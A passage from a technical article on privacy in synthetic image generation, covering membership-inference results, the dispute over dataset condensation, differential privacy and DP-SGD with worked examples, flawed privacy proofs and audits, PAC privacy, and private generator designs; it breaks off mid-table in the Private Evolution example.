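| Ordinary training on the photographs | 94.78% | 100% |
| Coreset selection | 92.57% | 72.94% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.09% | 43.38% |
| Diffusion | 82.64% | 12.65% |
| Dataset distillation, starting from outside images | 80.42% | 0.18% |
| DP-SGD, more accurate version | 90.36% | 9.31% |
| DP-SGD, more private version | 83.26% | 0.40% |

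The more private DP-SGD classifier was slightly more accurate than the diffusion classifier, leaked about a thirtieth as much, and took far less computation.

This appears to contradict Chung and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on diffusion images often balanced accuracy and privacy better than DP-SGD. Much of the difference is probably due to how the images were made. In the diffusion method in the table, each synthetic image starts from a private photograph and keeps its label, wrong or not. When Zhao and Zhang generated images from text alone, the attack did little better than guessing. Chung and colleagues' generators also worked from text prompts. However, the low rates may partly reflect the use of wrong labels as the test, because the label of an individual photograph has little effect on images made from a prompt.

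### The dispute over dataset condensation

Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022 that dataset condensation provides privacy "for free". They reported that attacks on classifiers trained on condensed images did little better than guessing, and that the images did not look like the originals. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) replied in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the evidence did not support the claim.

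The argument depends on comparing condensation with training on a random 1% of the photographs, which offers no protection. Attack advantage is twice the amount by which an attacker's success rate exceeds 50%. Dong and colleagues reported an advantage of 92.8% against the random 1% and about 1% against condensation. But they measured condensation over the whole dataset, and the random 1% only on those photographs and an equal number of others. The remaining 99% of the photographs were not used to train the classifier, so no attack could detect them. When Carlini and colleagues measured both methods over the whole dataset, the advantage against the random 1% was 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from condensation's. By this measure, publishing 500 of 50,000 private photographs would also count as nearly private.

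Carlini and colleagues also tested a harder case. They cut one CIFAR-10 class down to a single image, made a second version of the dataset with two images left in that class, and condensed both. An attacker given the resulting classifiers correctly identified the version 100% of the time.

The theoretical part of *Privacy for Free* has a similar gap. For the simplified method it analyses, each condensed image $s_i$ is a starting image $s_i'$ shifted by a fixed amount:

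$$s_i=s_i'-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_j'+\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the private photographs and $m$ is the number of condensed images. The shift makes the condensed set's average match that of the private set. If the starting images are themselves a random sample of private photographs, the two averages already nearly match, and the "synthetic" images are almost unchanged private photographs.

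Zhao and Zhang later measured this effect with the full method. Attacks detected 89% of the mislabelled photographs that had served as starting images, and 0.16% of those that had not. Starting from random noise removed nearly all of the leak but lowered accuracy from 84% to 73%.

### Why distance from the originals does not prove privacy

A holder might check a synthetic dataset for privacy problems by measuring how far each image is from its nearest real photograph. A small distance is good evidence of a problem, but the images may still be unsafe when the distances are large. Dong and colleagues relied partly on such comparisons.

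Zhao and Zhang describe a synthetic image from data-free distillation that scored only 0.166 against a private image on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. The two look unrelated to a person, yet the teacher's outputs for them had a correlation of nearly 0.999. When the student learned to copy the teacher's output for the synthetic image, it also learned what the teacher had memorised about the private one. This leak came through the teacher's detailed scores, so releasing images with plain class labels would not leak information in the same way. The example still shows that information about a photograph can survive outside its pixels.

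Information about a photograph can also be spread over many synthetic images. In Carlini and colleagues' two-image class, the condensed images carried information about both originals, and the attacker used a classifier trained on all the condensed images together. Comparing one synthetic image with one photograph at a time cannot measure this.

A dataset can also pass a membership inference test and still expose private photographs. When Zhao and Zhang started a distillation method called MTT from private photographs, attacks detected only 1.51% of the mislabelled ones. But the condensed images looked almost exactly like the original photographs, so anyone who received them could see the private pictures. A holder therefore has to check for both visible copies and membership leaks. Neither check covers attacks not yet invented, but differential privacy does, because epsilon limits every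 possible attack.

### Whether membership in ImageNet matters

Generally, nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a photograph is in ImageNet. The list of training images is public, and for most people, being in it shows only that a picture of them was once online. The attacker must also have the photograph already. Researchers use ImageNet because they can check whether the attacks' results are correct.

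Membership inference threatens privacy when belonging to the collection reveals something about the person. Someone who finds a photograph of a colleague's skin online learns far more than the picture shows if they can use a generator to tell that it came from a cancer dataset. The attacker may not need the exact file. Yu and colleagues' attack still worked well after they rotated the photographs by 10 degrees, added noise, or changed the brightness by half.

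High detection rates on ImageNet show that a generator of that kind and size retains information specific to individual photographs. A hospital that trained the same kind of generator on its patients' scans would have no reason to expect it to retain less.

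## Differential privacy: what it guarantees and to whom

Differential privacy limits what any attack on a generator could achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is a property of the training procedure, so a dataset holder has to build it in during training and cannot confirm it by looking at the generated images.

### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra photograph. Researchers call them neighbouring datasets. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

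$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

For example, $M$ could be a whole training run, and $S$ could be every generator that draws a recognisable picture of one particular woman. Her photograph may be in either $D$ or $D'$, so the inequality has to hold both ways. Including it can therefore change the chance of getting such a generator by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from $\delta$. This factor is 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 2,981 when it is 8.

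Delta is the probability the definition allows for failures worse than epsilon permits, and it has to be very small. A procedure that publishes one of $n$ photographs at random satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of about $1/n$, yet it always exposes somebody. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest a delta of $1/n^{1.1}$, which is about 0.0000002 for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. They call the privacy guarantee strong when epsilon is under 1 and reasonable when it is under 10.

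Some papers instead define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one photograph with another. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same epsilon is about twice as strong under that definition. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods of private image generation and found both definitions in use, so readers need to check which definition applies before comparing two published epsilons. The calculations below assume that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one photograph.

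### Hiding one person's effect with noise

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have melanoma. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. This largest possible change is the sensitivity, $\Delta$. The Gaussian mechanism adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma\Delta$, and for an epsilon below 1 it is enough to set

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

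With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 9.7. A true count of 300 might come out as 291 or 312, which is still useful, and nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular patient is in the data. A true count of 12 might come out as 3 or 22. The noise does not shrink with the count, so differential privacy suits large datasets much better than small ones.

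### DP-SGD, one step at a time

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient from a batch of photographs and uses it to update the model. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the error. DP-SGD turns each update into a Gaussian mechanism.

1. Put each photograph into the batch independently, with a small probability $q$. This is Poisson sampling.
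2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each photograph in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, by multiplying it by $\min(1,\,C/\lVert g_i\rVert)$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Suppose a model has two parameters and trains on a batch of two photographs, with clipping limit $C=1$ and noise multiplier $\sigma=1$. The first photograph's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second is $(0.3, -0.4)$, which has length 0.5, so it is unchanged. Their sum is $(0.9, 0.4)$. If the random noise is $(-0.7, 1.1)$, the noisy sum is $(0.2, 1.5)$, and dividing by two gives $(0.1, 0.75)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by $-0.01$ and $-0.075$. Ordinary training, without clipping or noise,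 would have changed them by $-0.165$ and $-0.18$.

Clipping limits each photograph's contribution to the sum to a length of 1, because a very unusual photograph could otherwise change the sum by any amount. Removing the first photograph changes the sum by this maximum, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

The noise is much larger than the gradients in this example because the batch is tiny. A larger batch increases the sum of the gradients but not the noise, so Gong and colleagues trained most of their generators on batches of 4,096. But noise is added for every parameter, and their diffusion models have 3.8 million, so with $C=1$ and $\sigma=1$ the noise has a total length of about 1,950. The sum of the 4,096 clipped gradients could reach a length of 4,096 only if every photograph's gradient pointed in exactly the same direction, which does not happen with real photographs.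 This is much of the reason that private training reduces accuracy, and that adding parameters can reduce it further.

### Adding up the cost, and generating images for free

Training takes thousands of updates, and each one reveals a little. Under basic composition the epsilons simply add up, so 1,000 steps at an epsilon of 0.01 each would cost 10. Random errors partly cancel, however, and a better bound for $k$ steps is

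$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\,\varepsilon+k\,\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

where $\delta'$ is a small extra delta that the holder accepts in return. With $\delta'=0.00001$, the same 1,000 steps cost about 1.6.

Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, because an attacker does not know which updates used a given photograph. If a step has an epsilon of 1 for the photographs in its batch, and the batch is a random 1% of the dataset, its epsilon for the whole dataset is only about 0.017. Programs called privacy accountants use these reductions to calculate a total epsilon. Newer accountants give tighter totals, so a paper can appear to improve on an older one merely by using a better accountant on the same training run, as Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*.

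Post-processing is the property that matters most for replacing a dataset. Nothing anyone does with the output of a differentially private procedure can weaken the guarantee, as long as they do not use the original photographs again. If the holder trains the generator with differential privacy, they can draw as many images from it and train as many classifiers on them as they like, all at the original epsilon and delta.

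This no longer holds once the original photographs are used again. One defence against memorisation is to discard synthetic images that look too much like an original, which requires checking them against the originals. That filtering step needs its own privacy accounting.

Generating unlimited images without further privacy loss also requires private training. In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) studied whether the random noise that a diffusion model adds during generation could protect privacy instead. They replaced the neural network with a simple formula that averages over the private images directly, because they could calculate how much one image affects it. Each new picture uses the private data again, so the privacy loss grows with the number of pictures. Their guarantee does not cover ordinary neural networks, because nobody can calculate how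 much one photograph affects them.

### What epsilon means for an attacker

An attacker who tries to detect members has a false-positive rate (FPR) and a true-positive rate (TPR). Every attack on an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private procedure must satisfy two inequalities, which *Picture the Epsilon* sets out:

$$\text{FPR}+e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR})\ge 1-\delta,\qquad (1-\text{TPR})+e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}\ge 1-\delta.$$

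Solving both for the true-positive rate and ignoring the tiny delta gives

$$\text{TPR}\le\min\{\,e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR},\;\; 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR})\,\}.$$

The last column of this table assumes that half the candidates are members. The limit on the attacker's success rate is then $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$.

| Epsilon | Most members an attack can detect at 1% false positives | Highest possible success rate |
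|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 1 is a serious restriction on an attacker. At 8, the inequalities permit an attack that detects almost everyone.

These limits follow from epsilon and delta alone, and a procedure that uses Gaussian noise leaks less than they allow. If the largest effect of one photograph is $\mu$ times the standard deviation of the noise, the best possible attack has

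$$\text{TPR}=1-\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\mu\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise that only just achieves an epsilon of 8 with a delta of 0.000001 has a $\mu$ of about 1.53, and no attack on it can detect more than about 21% of members at 1% false positives. DP-SGD's random batches change the curve somewhat, so 21% is a rough guide. It is far below 99.97%, but a patient would hardly call it negligible.

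### Why large epsilons still stop known attacks

Companies often use an epsilon of 7 or more, and models trained this way have resisted the best available membership attacks. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that realistic attackers know less than the definition of differential privacy assumes. The definition protects against someone who knows every record except the one in question. A more realistic attacker knows only a pool of people, such as everyone with a certain health insurer, and that the dataset is a random half of them. This attacker's uncertainty about the other records also hides the target.

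Lowy and colleagues calculated how much stronger the privacy guarantee is against a realistic attacker than an all-knowing one, for a simple private procedure that picks one option from a list. For some pools, an epsilon of 7.5 against the all-knowing attacker became 0.1 against the realistic one, who could then guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time. The benefit shrank when the data were more spread out, because a person who differs from everyone else is easier to spot. They ran these simulations on random points and did not test image generators.

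An attacker on a released generator also usually sees only the final model or its images, while the accounting for DP-SGD covers someone who sees the model after every update. What an attacker can detect also depends on the type of model. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the two types at epsilons of 1, 5 and 10 and concluded that private GANs resist membership attacks better than private diffusion models with the same formal guarantee.

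*Stolen Memories* (2019), however, attacked privately trained classifiers at various epsilons and concluded that the practical benefits of a large epsilon "cannot be taken for granted". Attacks also improve, as the tailored attack on VAR-d30 in the previous section shows.

A large epsilon may be a sensible choice for a hospital that shares images with a few partners under contract, because the hospital can judge who might attack and how. It is harder to justify for a generator that is published permanently, because at an epsilon of 8 the formal guarantee gives little assurance against future attacks.

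### One image or one person

For image datasets, differential privacy is usually defined by comparing datasets that differ by one image, so the guarantee covers one image. It covers one person to the same degree only if nobody appears in more than one image. CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, has 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, an average of about 3.5 each.

The guarantee is weaker for a patient with several images because the definition has to be applied once for each image. Removing three images takes three steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can change the probabilities by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so epsilon becomes $3\varepsilon$ and delta grows to $\delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon})$. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend setting delta to the largest power of ten that does not exceed $1/n$, which is 0.000001 for CheXpert. This table shows the most that an attack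 could detect at 1% false positives, for patients with different numbers of images.

| Images of the patient | Epsilon 1, general limit | Epsilon 1, Gaussian noise | Epsilon 8, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 21% |
| 3 | 20% | 5.3% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99% | 52% | over 99% |

At an epsilon of 8, the general formula gives a patient with three images an epsilon of 24 and a delta of 8.9, and a delta above 1 guarantees nothing. The Gaussian columns give tighter bounds but still leave that patient almost unprotected. They describe the worst case, in which all the images push the model in the same direction. X-rays of the same chest might well come close to that.

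The remedy is to treat all of a patient's images as one record. The hospital limits how many images each patient contributes, then clips the patient's combined gradient. CheXpert then has 64,540 records instead of 224,316, so there is less data to average out the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protection at this level or higher wherever possible, but add that it is never perfect because it needs a reliable record of who is in each example. A patient with two hospital numbers would count as two people, so their epsilon would be 2 if the hospital had promised 1.

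ImageNet has no record of which photographs show the same person, so a holder could offer protection only per photograph. Repeated copies of a photograph weaken even that protection. If the same picture appears 100 times in the training data, as some of those extracted from Stable Diffusion did, a guarantee with an epsilon of 0.1 becomes one with an epsilon of 10. The stated epsilon therefore means little unless duplicates are removed before private training.

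*Picture the Epsilon* uses a third unit, for software that alters one picture of a face and releases the result. In this setting, any two people count as neighbours, and an attacker who sees the altered picture tries to tell which of them it shows. The guarantee protects the person's identity in the released picture, but it does not apply to training, where the question is whether a person's photographs were used to train a model.

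### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a group, because a generator would reveal them whether or not any one person took part. An employer who learns from the generator that people with a certain implant usually have a certain disease can still guess the diagnosis of an employee who has the implant.

A family's shared medical history is an intermediate case. If five relatives' records all mention it, the protection weakens as it does for a patient with five images.

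Differential privacy does not protect photographs outside the private dataset. The same picture may be on a social media page or in the public collection used to pretrain the generator. A second hospital may also hold scans of the same patient and release its own generator. Even if both hospitals trained with differential privacy, the patient's total epsilon is the sum of the two hospitals' epsilons, and neither hospital may know about the other.

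The guarantee also covers only what the procedure releases, so it does nothing for originals that the holder never deleted.

### When a stated guarantee is false

A published epsilon depends on a correct proof and on code that matches it. Mokhtari and colleagues note that it is "notoriously easy to have bugs" in such proofs. They run a public leaderboard for private image classification that labels every result unverified until someone else has checked it.

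The most widespread mismatch is in sampling. Most accounting assumes Poisson sampling, which is slow on large datasets because the computer must fetch random photographs for every batch and the batches vary in size. Programmers usually shuffle the photographs once and work through them in equal batches. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), common practice is to shuffle and then report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. Shuffling gives less protection, since an attacker knows each photograph contributes exactly once in every pass.

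Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of shuffling in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. A small classifier trained on pictures of clothing with a stated epsilon of 1.0 had an actual epsilon of at least 3.46 when the batches held 100 images. At a 1% false positive rate, that raises the limit on an attacker's detection rate from 2.7% to about 32%. With batches of 1,000, they measured an epsilon of 0.96, consistent with the stated value. The gaps were largest with small batches and powerful attackers. Two variants of shuffling were worse, and one had a measured epsilon ten times its stated value of 0.1.

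A second error lies in step 5 of DP-SGD, which divides the noisy sum by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof covers only the noisy sum, not the division that follows. If the program divides by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of photographs, then adding a photograph slightly shrinks the noise in every parameter. A model has so many parameters that an attacker can estimate the size of the noise very precisely. Going from four photographs to five shrinks the noise by a fifth, which is easy to detect.

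Wang and colleagues tested single training updates of four published methods, including the private image generators PrivImage and DP-FETA, by comparing a dataset of four images with one of five. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. For three of them, the released code did not match the papers' descriptions, so the team rebuilt the training on an older version of Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

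The result is less alarming for a large dataset. With 60,000 photographs, adding one more shrinks the noise by one part in 60,000. An attacker who sees one update of a model with 1.5 million parameters can measure the noise only to about one part in 1,700, so the change reveals very little. But the privacy accounting allows only a tiny leak per update, and training takes thousands of updates. Wang and colleagues calculate that at this size the guarantee per update is still noticeably weaker than claimed for three of the four methods, including both image generators. They could not confirm this by experiment because their test is too slow for large datasets. Dividing by a constant chosen in advance, regardless of the number of photographs, would remove the problem because it is only post-processing.

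Tuning is a third source of error. Researchers often train several classifiers on the synthetic images, test them all on the real private images and report the best. This choice depends on the private images, but they don't count its privacy cost, and it inflates the reported accuracy. When Gong and colleagues chose the classifier in ways that respect differential privacy, accuracy at an epsilon of 1 fell by an average of 1.33% or 4.48% across seven datasets, depending on the method. Developers make similar choices when they set the generator's training options, and again don't count the privacy cost. Gong and colleagues don't count it either, though they keep to default settings to limit the problem.

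The fourth case is a dispute over a proof. Training a diffusion model already adds noise to every photograph. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued in *dp-promise* that at high noise levels this noise provides differential privacy by itself, so DP-SGD is needed only at low noise levels. Using less DP-SGD noise produced better images at the same stated epsilon.

In an appendix, Gong and colleagues argue that the method does not strictly satisfy the definition. The noise in a Gaussian mechanism has to stay secret. But the training error of a diffusion model uses the noise $e$ as well as the noisy image $x_t$. Anyone with both, and the noise level $t$, can recover the photograph exactly:

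$$x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,e}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

A pixel of 0.5, noised at a level where $\bar{\alpha}_t=0.01$ with $e=1.2$, becomes about 1.244, which looks like static. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.05, and dividing by 0.1 gives back 0.5.

This objection looks correct. The *dp-promise* proof relies on post-processing, which applies only if the training uses nothing except the noisy image. The stated epsilon therefore has no valid proof, though the objection does not show that an attacker who has only the finished generator could recover photographs, since the noise is not released with it. Gong and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark to prevent others from wrongly using it, but researchers were still listing it among private methods in October 2026.

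### Auditing a guarantee

An audit tests a stated epsilon by attacking the procedure. The auditor runs the training many times, sometimes with a chosen photograph and sometimes without, and has an attack guess which it was each time. From the error rates the auditor works out an upper bound $\bar\alpha$ on the false-positive rate and $\bar\beta$ on the rate of missed members, usually with 95% confidence. The attack limits then work in reverse, and the true epsilon must be at least

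$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\;\ln\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\;0\right\}.$$

If an attack wrongly flags at most 1% of the runs without the photograph and correctly flags at least 20% of the runs with it, epsilon is at least $\ln(0.20/0.01)$, or about 3, so a claim that epsilon is 1 would be false.

An audit can show that a privacy guarantee fails but can't prove that it holds, because a stronger attack might still break it. An audit also tests only the code that the auditor runs. Earlier audits found no fault with DP-SGD, but according to Wang, Cui and colleagues, those audits tested a version without the division step.

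The number of runs limits what an audit can find. With 5,000 runs on each side and an attack that never errs, the auditor can conclude only that each error rate is below about 0.07%, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7. An audit of that size could not disprove a claimed epsilon of 8 even for a procedure with no privacy. Repeating the training 10,000 times is also infeasible for a large image generator. Some methods need only one run, but Annamalai and colleagues avoided them because these methods underestimate the true leak by too much.

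Some figures that look like audited epsilons are not valid lower bounds. *Picture the Epsilon* tested four ways of calculating an audited epsilon on artificial data with a known answer. Two gave large values even when the outputs for two people had exactly the same distribution, so no attack could work. A third was often infinite in the same case, because by luck the attack made no false positives at some threshold. The fourth chose its attack on one set of samples and measured it on a fresh set. Its lower bounds were valid but often 0, which rules out no value of epsilon.

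Audits are still useful for questions the formal guarantee does not cover. A hospital that has promised protection per image can insert ten images of one invented patient and measure how easily an attack detects them.

### PAC privacy, a different promise

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, use another definition, which they consider closer to what people worry about. PAC privacy compares an attacker's chance of reconstructing a private image before and after the release. If the chance is $p_0$ for someone who knows only what such images generally look like, and $p$ for someone who also has the generator, then the guarantee with budget $\beta$ is

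$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\le\beta.$$

With a $p_0$ of 1% and a $\beta$ of 0.1, for example, the attacker's chance can rise to about 8%.

Miao and colleagues start with a diffusion model pretrained on public images and use the private images to train only a small add-on. They repeat the training on random resamples of the private data to see how much the add-on varies, then add noise once to the final version, with more noise in the directions that vary more. The generated images are more useful because this method avoids adding noise at every training step, as DP-SGD does. In their experiments, classifiers trained on these images were more accurate than classifiers trained on DP-SGD images at the same reconstruction limit.

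That comparison favours PAC privacy because it does not account for differential privacy's stronger guarantee, which holds for every dataset and every person in it. The PAC limit is an average over the datasets that the hospital might have collected, so a patient with a very unusual scan could be at greater risk than the limit suggests. The proof also assumes that the holder knows exactly how much the add-on varies, but in practice the holder estimates this from the private data.

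PAC privacy may suit a dataset holder whose main concern is that someone will reconstruct a face or a scan. It is a poor fit for the cancer photographs in the membership section, where the harm comes from learning that a particular person is in the dataset.

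## How generators are built with differential privacy

Every differentially private generator adds random noise somewhere between the photographs and the images it releases. Gong and colleagues sort the methods in their benchmark by whether they add the noise to a summary of the photographs, to the signals that train the generator, or to the choice among images that a public model has already generated.

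| What receives the noise | How often | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the photographs | Once | DP-MERF, DP-NTK |
| The training signal | At every update | DP-GAN, GS-WGAN, DP-Kernel, DPDM, DP-LDM, DP-LoRA, PrivImage |
| The choice of images | Once per round | Private Evolution |
| A summary, then the training signal | A few times, then at every update | DP-FETA |

Where the noise is added matters because the Gaussian mechanism adds noise of the same size to every number it protects. The total length of the noise on $d$ numbers is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the noise on one, while clipping limits each photograph's signal to a fixed length. Spreading the signal over 100 times as many numbers therefore makes the noise about ten times longer without raising the limit on the signal.

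### Noise on a summary of the photographs

*DP-MERF* (2020) reduces the whole collection to one list of averages, adds noise to the list once, and trains a generator to produce images with the same averages. The program first draws $K/2$ random lists of weights $\omega_j$. It then turns each image $h$, written as a long list of pixel values, into $K$ numbers called random features:

$$\phi_j(h)=\sqrt{2/K}\,\cos(\omega_j\cdot h),\qquad \phi_{j+K/2}(h)=\sqrt{2/K}\,\sin(\omega_j\cdot h).$$

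Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, each pair adds $2/K$ to the squared length of the list, and the $K/2$ pairs add up to exactly 1. Every photograph has a feature list of length 1, however unusual it is, so the program has nothing to clip. One photograph among $n$ can change the average list $\mu$ by at most $1/n$, and the holder adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma/n$ to get $\tilde\mu$. The generator $G$ then trains to minimise

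$$\Big\|\tilde\mu-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(G(z_i))\Big\|^2.$$

This training never touches the photographs again, so by post-processing it can run for as many steps as the holder likes.

With 60,000 photographs and a $\sigma$ of 5, which keeps epsilon just under 1 at a delta of 0.00001, the noise on each feature is about 0.00008. Over 10,000 features, the noise has a length of about 0.008, while the average list can have a length of up to 1. Training the small diffusion model in the previous section added noise of length 1,950 to a sum whose length could not exceed 4,096, with fresh noise at every update.

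This approach is limited because the generator can learn only what the averages record. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022) retrained PEARL, a related method that also relies on one noisy summary, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Classifiers trained on its images reached 77.6% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.2 and 78.8% at an epsilon of 10. Raising the privacy budget fiftyfold improved accuracy by only about one point, so noise was not the main limit on the method's accuracy. At the small privacy budget of epsilon 0.2, however, Gong and colleagues found that methods that add noise to a few summary numbers beat those that add it to a network's gradients.

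Later work has tried to make the summary richer. DP-NTK takes its features from a neural network's gradients. A single noisy average can lead to images that are too alike, so DP-Kernel instead adds noise to the mismatch score during training.

*Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates images without training a generator. A public network, CLIP, turns each photograph into a list of 768 numbers. A differentially private algorithm groups these lists into clusters, and the program releases a noisy average and a noisy spread for each cluster. It then draws new lists from bell curves with those averages and spreads, and a public decoder turns them into images. Each of the five steps that use the private data, including two optional filters that discard poor results, gets a fifth of epsilon. The proof requires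 well-separated clusters, though the method also worked on ordinary datasets where nobody had checked the separation. The public encoder and decoder limit the quality of the images.

### Noise on what a GAN's generator learns

In a GAN, only the discriminator trains on photographs. DP-GAN trains the discriminator with DP-SGD, and the generator has the same privacy guarantee because it learns only from the discriminator's scores. This method adds noise to every weight of the discriminator, even though the holder discards that network after training.

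Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, protect only what passes from the discriminator to the generator. The chain rule splits the generator's gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial G(z)}\cdot\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta_G}.$$

The first factor, the upstream gradient, has one number for each pixel of the generated image, giving the direction in which that pixel should change to make the image look more real. The second factor describes how each of the generator's weights affects each pixel, and it is computed without using any photographs.

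1. The discriminator trains on photographs and generated images, without noise.
2. The generator draws an image, and the program calculates the discriminator's upstream gradient for it.
3. The program clips the upstream gradient and adds noise.
4. It multiplies the result by the second factor and updates the generator.

For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the method adds noise to 784 numbers, even if the generator has millions of weights. The holder can also train the discriminator at length beforehand without weakening the privacy guarantee. The method also works when several institutions hold the photographs and cannot pool them.

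In return, the holder must never release the discriminator, because it has no privacy protection. Each generated image's upstream gradient also needs its own noise, however many photographs the discriminator trained on. Dockhorn and colleagues warn that DP-SGD may worsen two common failures of GAN training, non-convergence and mode collapse.

### Reusing a photograph in a private diffusion model

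Dockhorn and colleagues were the first to train diffusion models with DP-SGD, in a method they call DPDM. A diffusion model is trained to minimize a squared error, without a GAN's discriminator. Its network also learns a simpler function than a GAN's generator, because it removes a little noise at a time instead of producing an image in one step. This suits private training, where the privacy budget limits the number of updates.

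The difficulty is that diffusion training is itself very random. Each time a photograph comes up, the program picks one noise level and one pattern of noise, and the resulting gradient may point almost anywhere. Ordinary training averages this out over hundreds of thousands of updates. DPDM averages it out inside each update, by making $K$ noisy copies of photograph $i$ and taking the mean of their errors:

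$$\tilde l_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} l_i(t_k,\epsilon_k).$$

Here $l_i(t_k,\epsilon_k)$ is the error at noise level $t_k$ with noise pattern $\epsilon_k$. The program calculates one gradient from the mean error, clips it, and then adds DP-SGD's noise. Dockhorn and colleagues call this averaging noise multiplicity and prove that the variance of the error falls as $1/K$.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the clipping limit is 1, and four noisy copies of one photograph give the gradients $(1.4, 0.8)$, $(-0.2, -0.6)$, $(0.9, -0.5)$ and $(0.3, 0.3)$. Their mean is $(0.6, 0)$, which needs no clipping. Using only the first copy would have given a clipped gradient of about $(0.87, 0.50)$, which is 30 degrees away from the mean, and using only the second would have given one about 108 degrees away, so the update would have gone partly backwards.

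Using a photograph four times in one update uses no more of the privacy budget than using it once, because the four copies are combined into a single gradient of length at most 1. Removing the photograph therefore changes the sum of gradients by at most 1. If the program clipped the four gradients separately and then added them, removing the photograph could change the sum by 4. The privacy guarantee does not depend on the noise added to the copies, which dp-promise mistakenly counted as protection.

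Extra copies increase computation but not privacy loss. On MNIST at an epsilon of 1, going from one copy to 32 cut the FID from 76.9 to 34.8, by which point the gains had nearly leveled off. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also flipped and cropped the copies, and results were still improving at 128 copies, where they stopped because of the computation required.

The choice of noise levels used in training also matters. Dockhorn and colleagues found that at a small epsilon the model should train more often at high noise levels, where it learns outlines and overall layout. Two set-ups that differed mainly in this respect gave classifiers with 84.4% and 49.2% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.2. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues started from a model pretrained on ImageNet and favoured the middle levels, because such a model can already handle very light and very heavy noise on any kind of image.

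DPDM also uses very small networks, with about 1.8 million parameters, while the best CIFAR-10 generator at the time had more than 100 million. Networks this small can generate digits and clothing but are too limited for varied colour photographs. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, DPDM reached a poor FID of 97.7, so most later methods either start from a public model or find more efficient ways to teach the basics.

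### Noise on the choice of images

Private Evolution, described in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023), uses a public generator that can draw random images and variations on a given image. It uses the private photographs only to choose which generated images to vary next, and trains no model on them.

Suppose a hospital has 100 scans and the public generator has produced five candidates. For each scan, the hospital's program gives one vote to the closest candidate. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each candidate's vote count, subtracts a threshold of 10, and sets negative results to zero.

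| Candidate | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | After the threshold | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | +4 | 56 | 46 | 68% |
| B | 31 | −6 | 25 | 15 | 22% |
| C | 14 | +3 | 17 | 7 | 10% |
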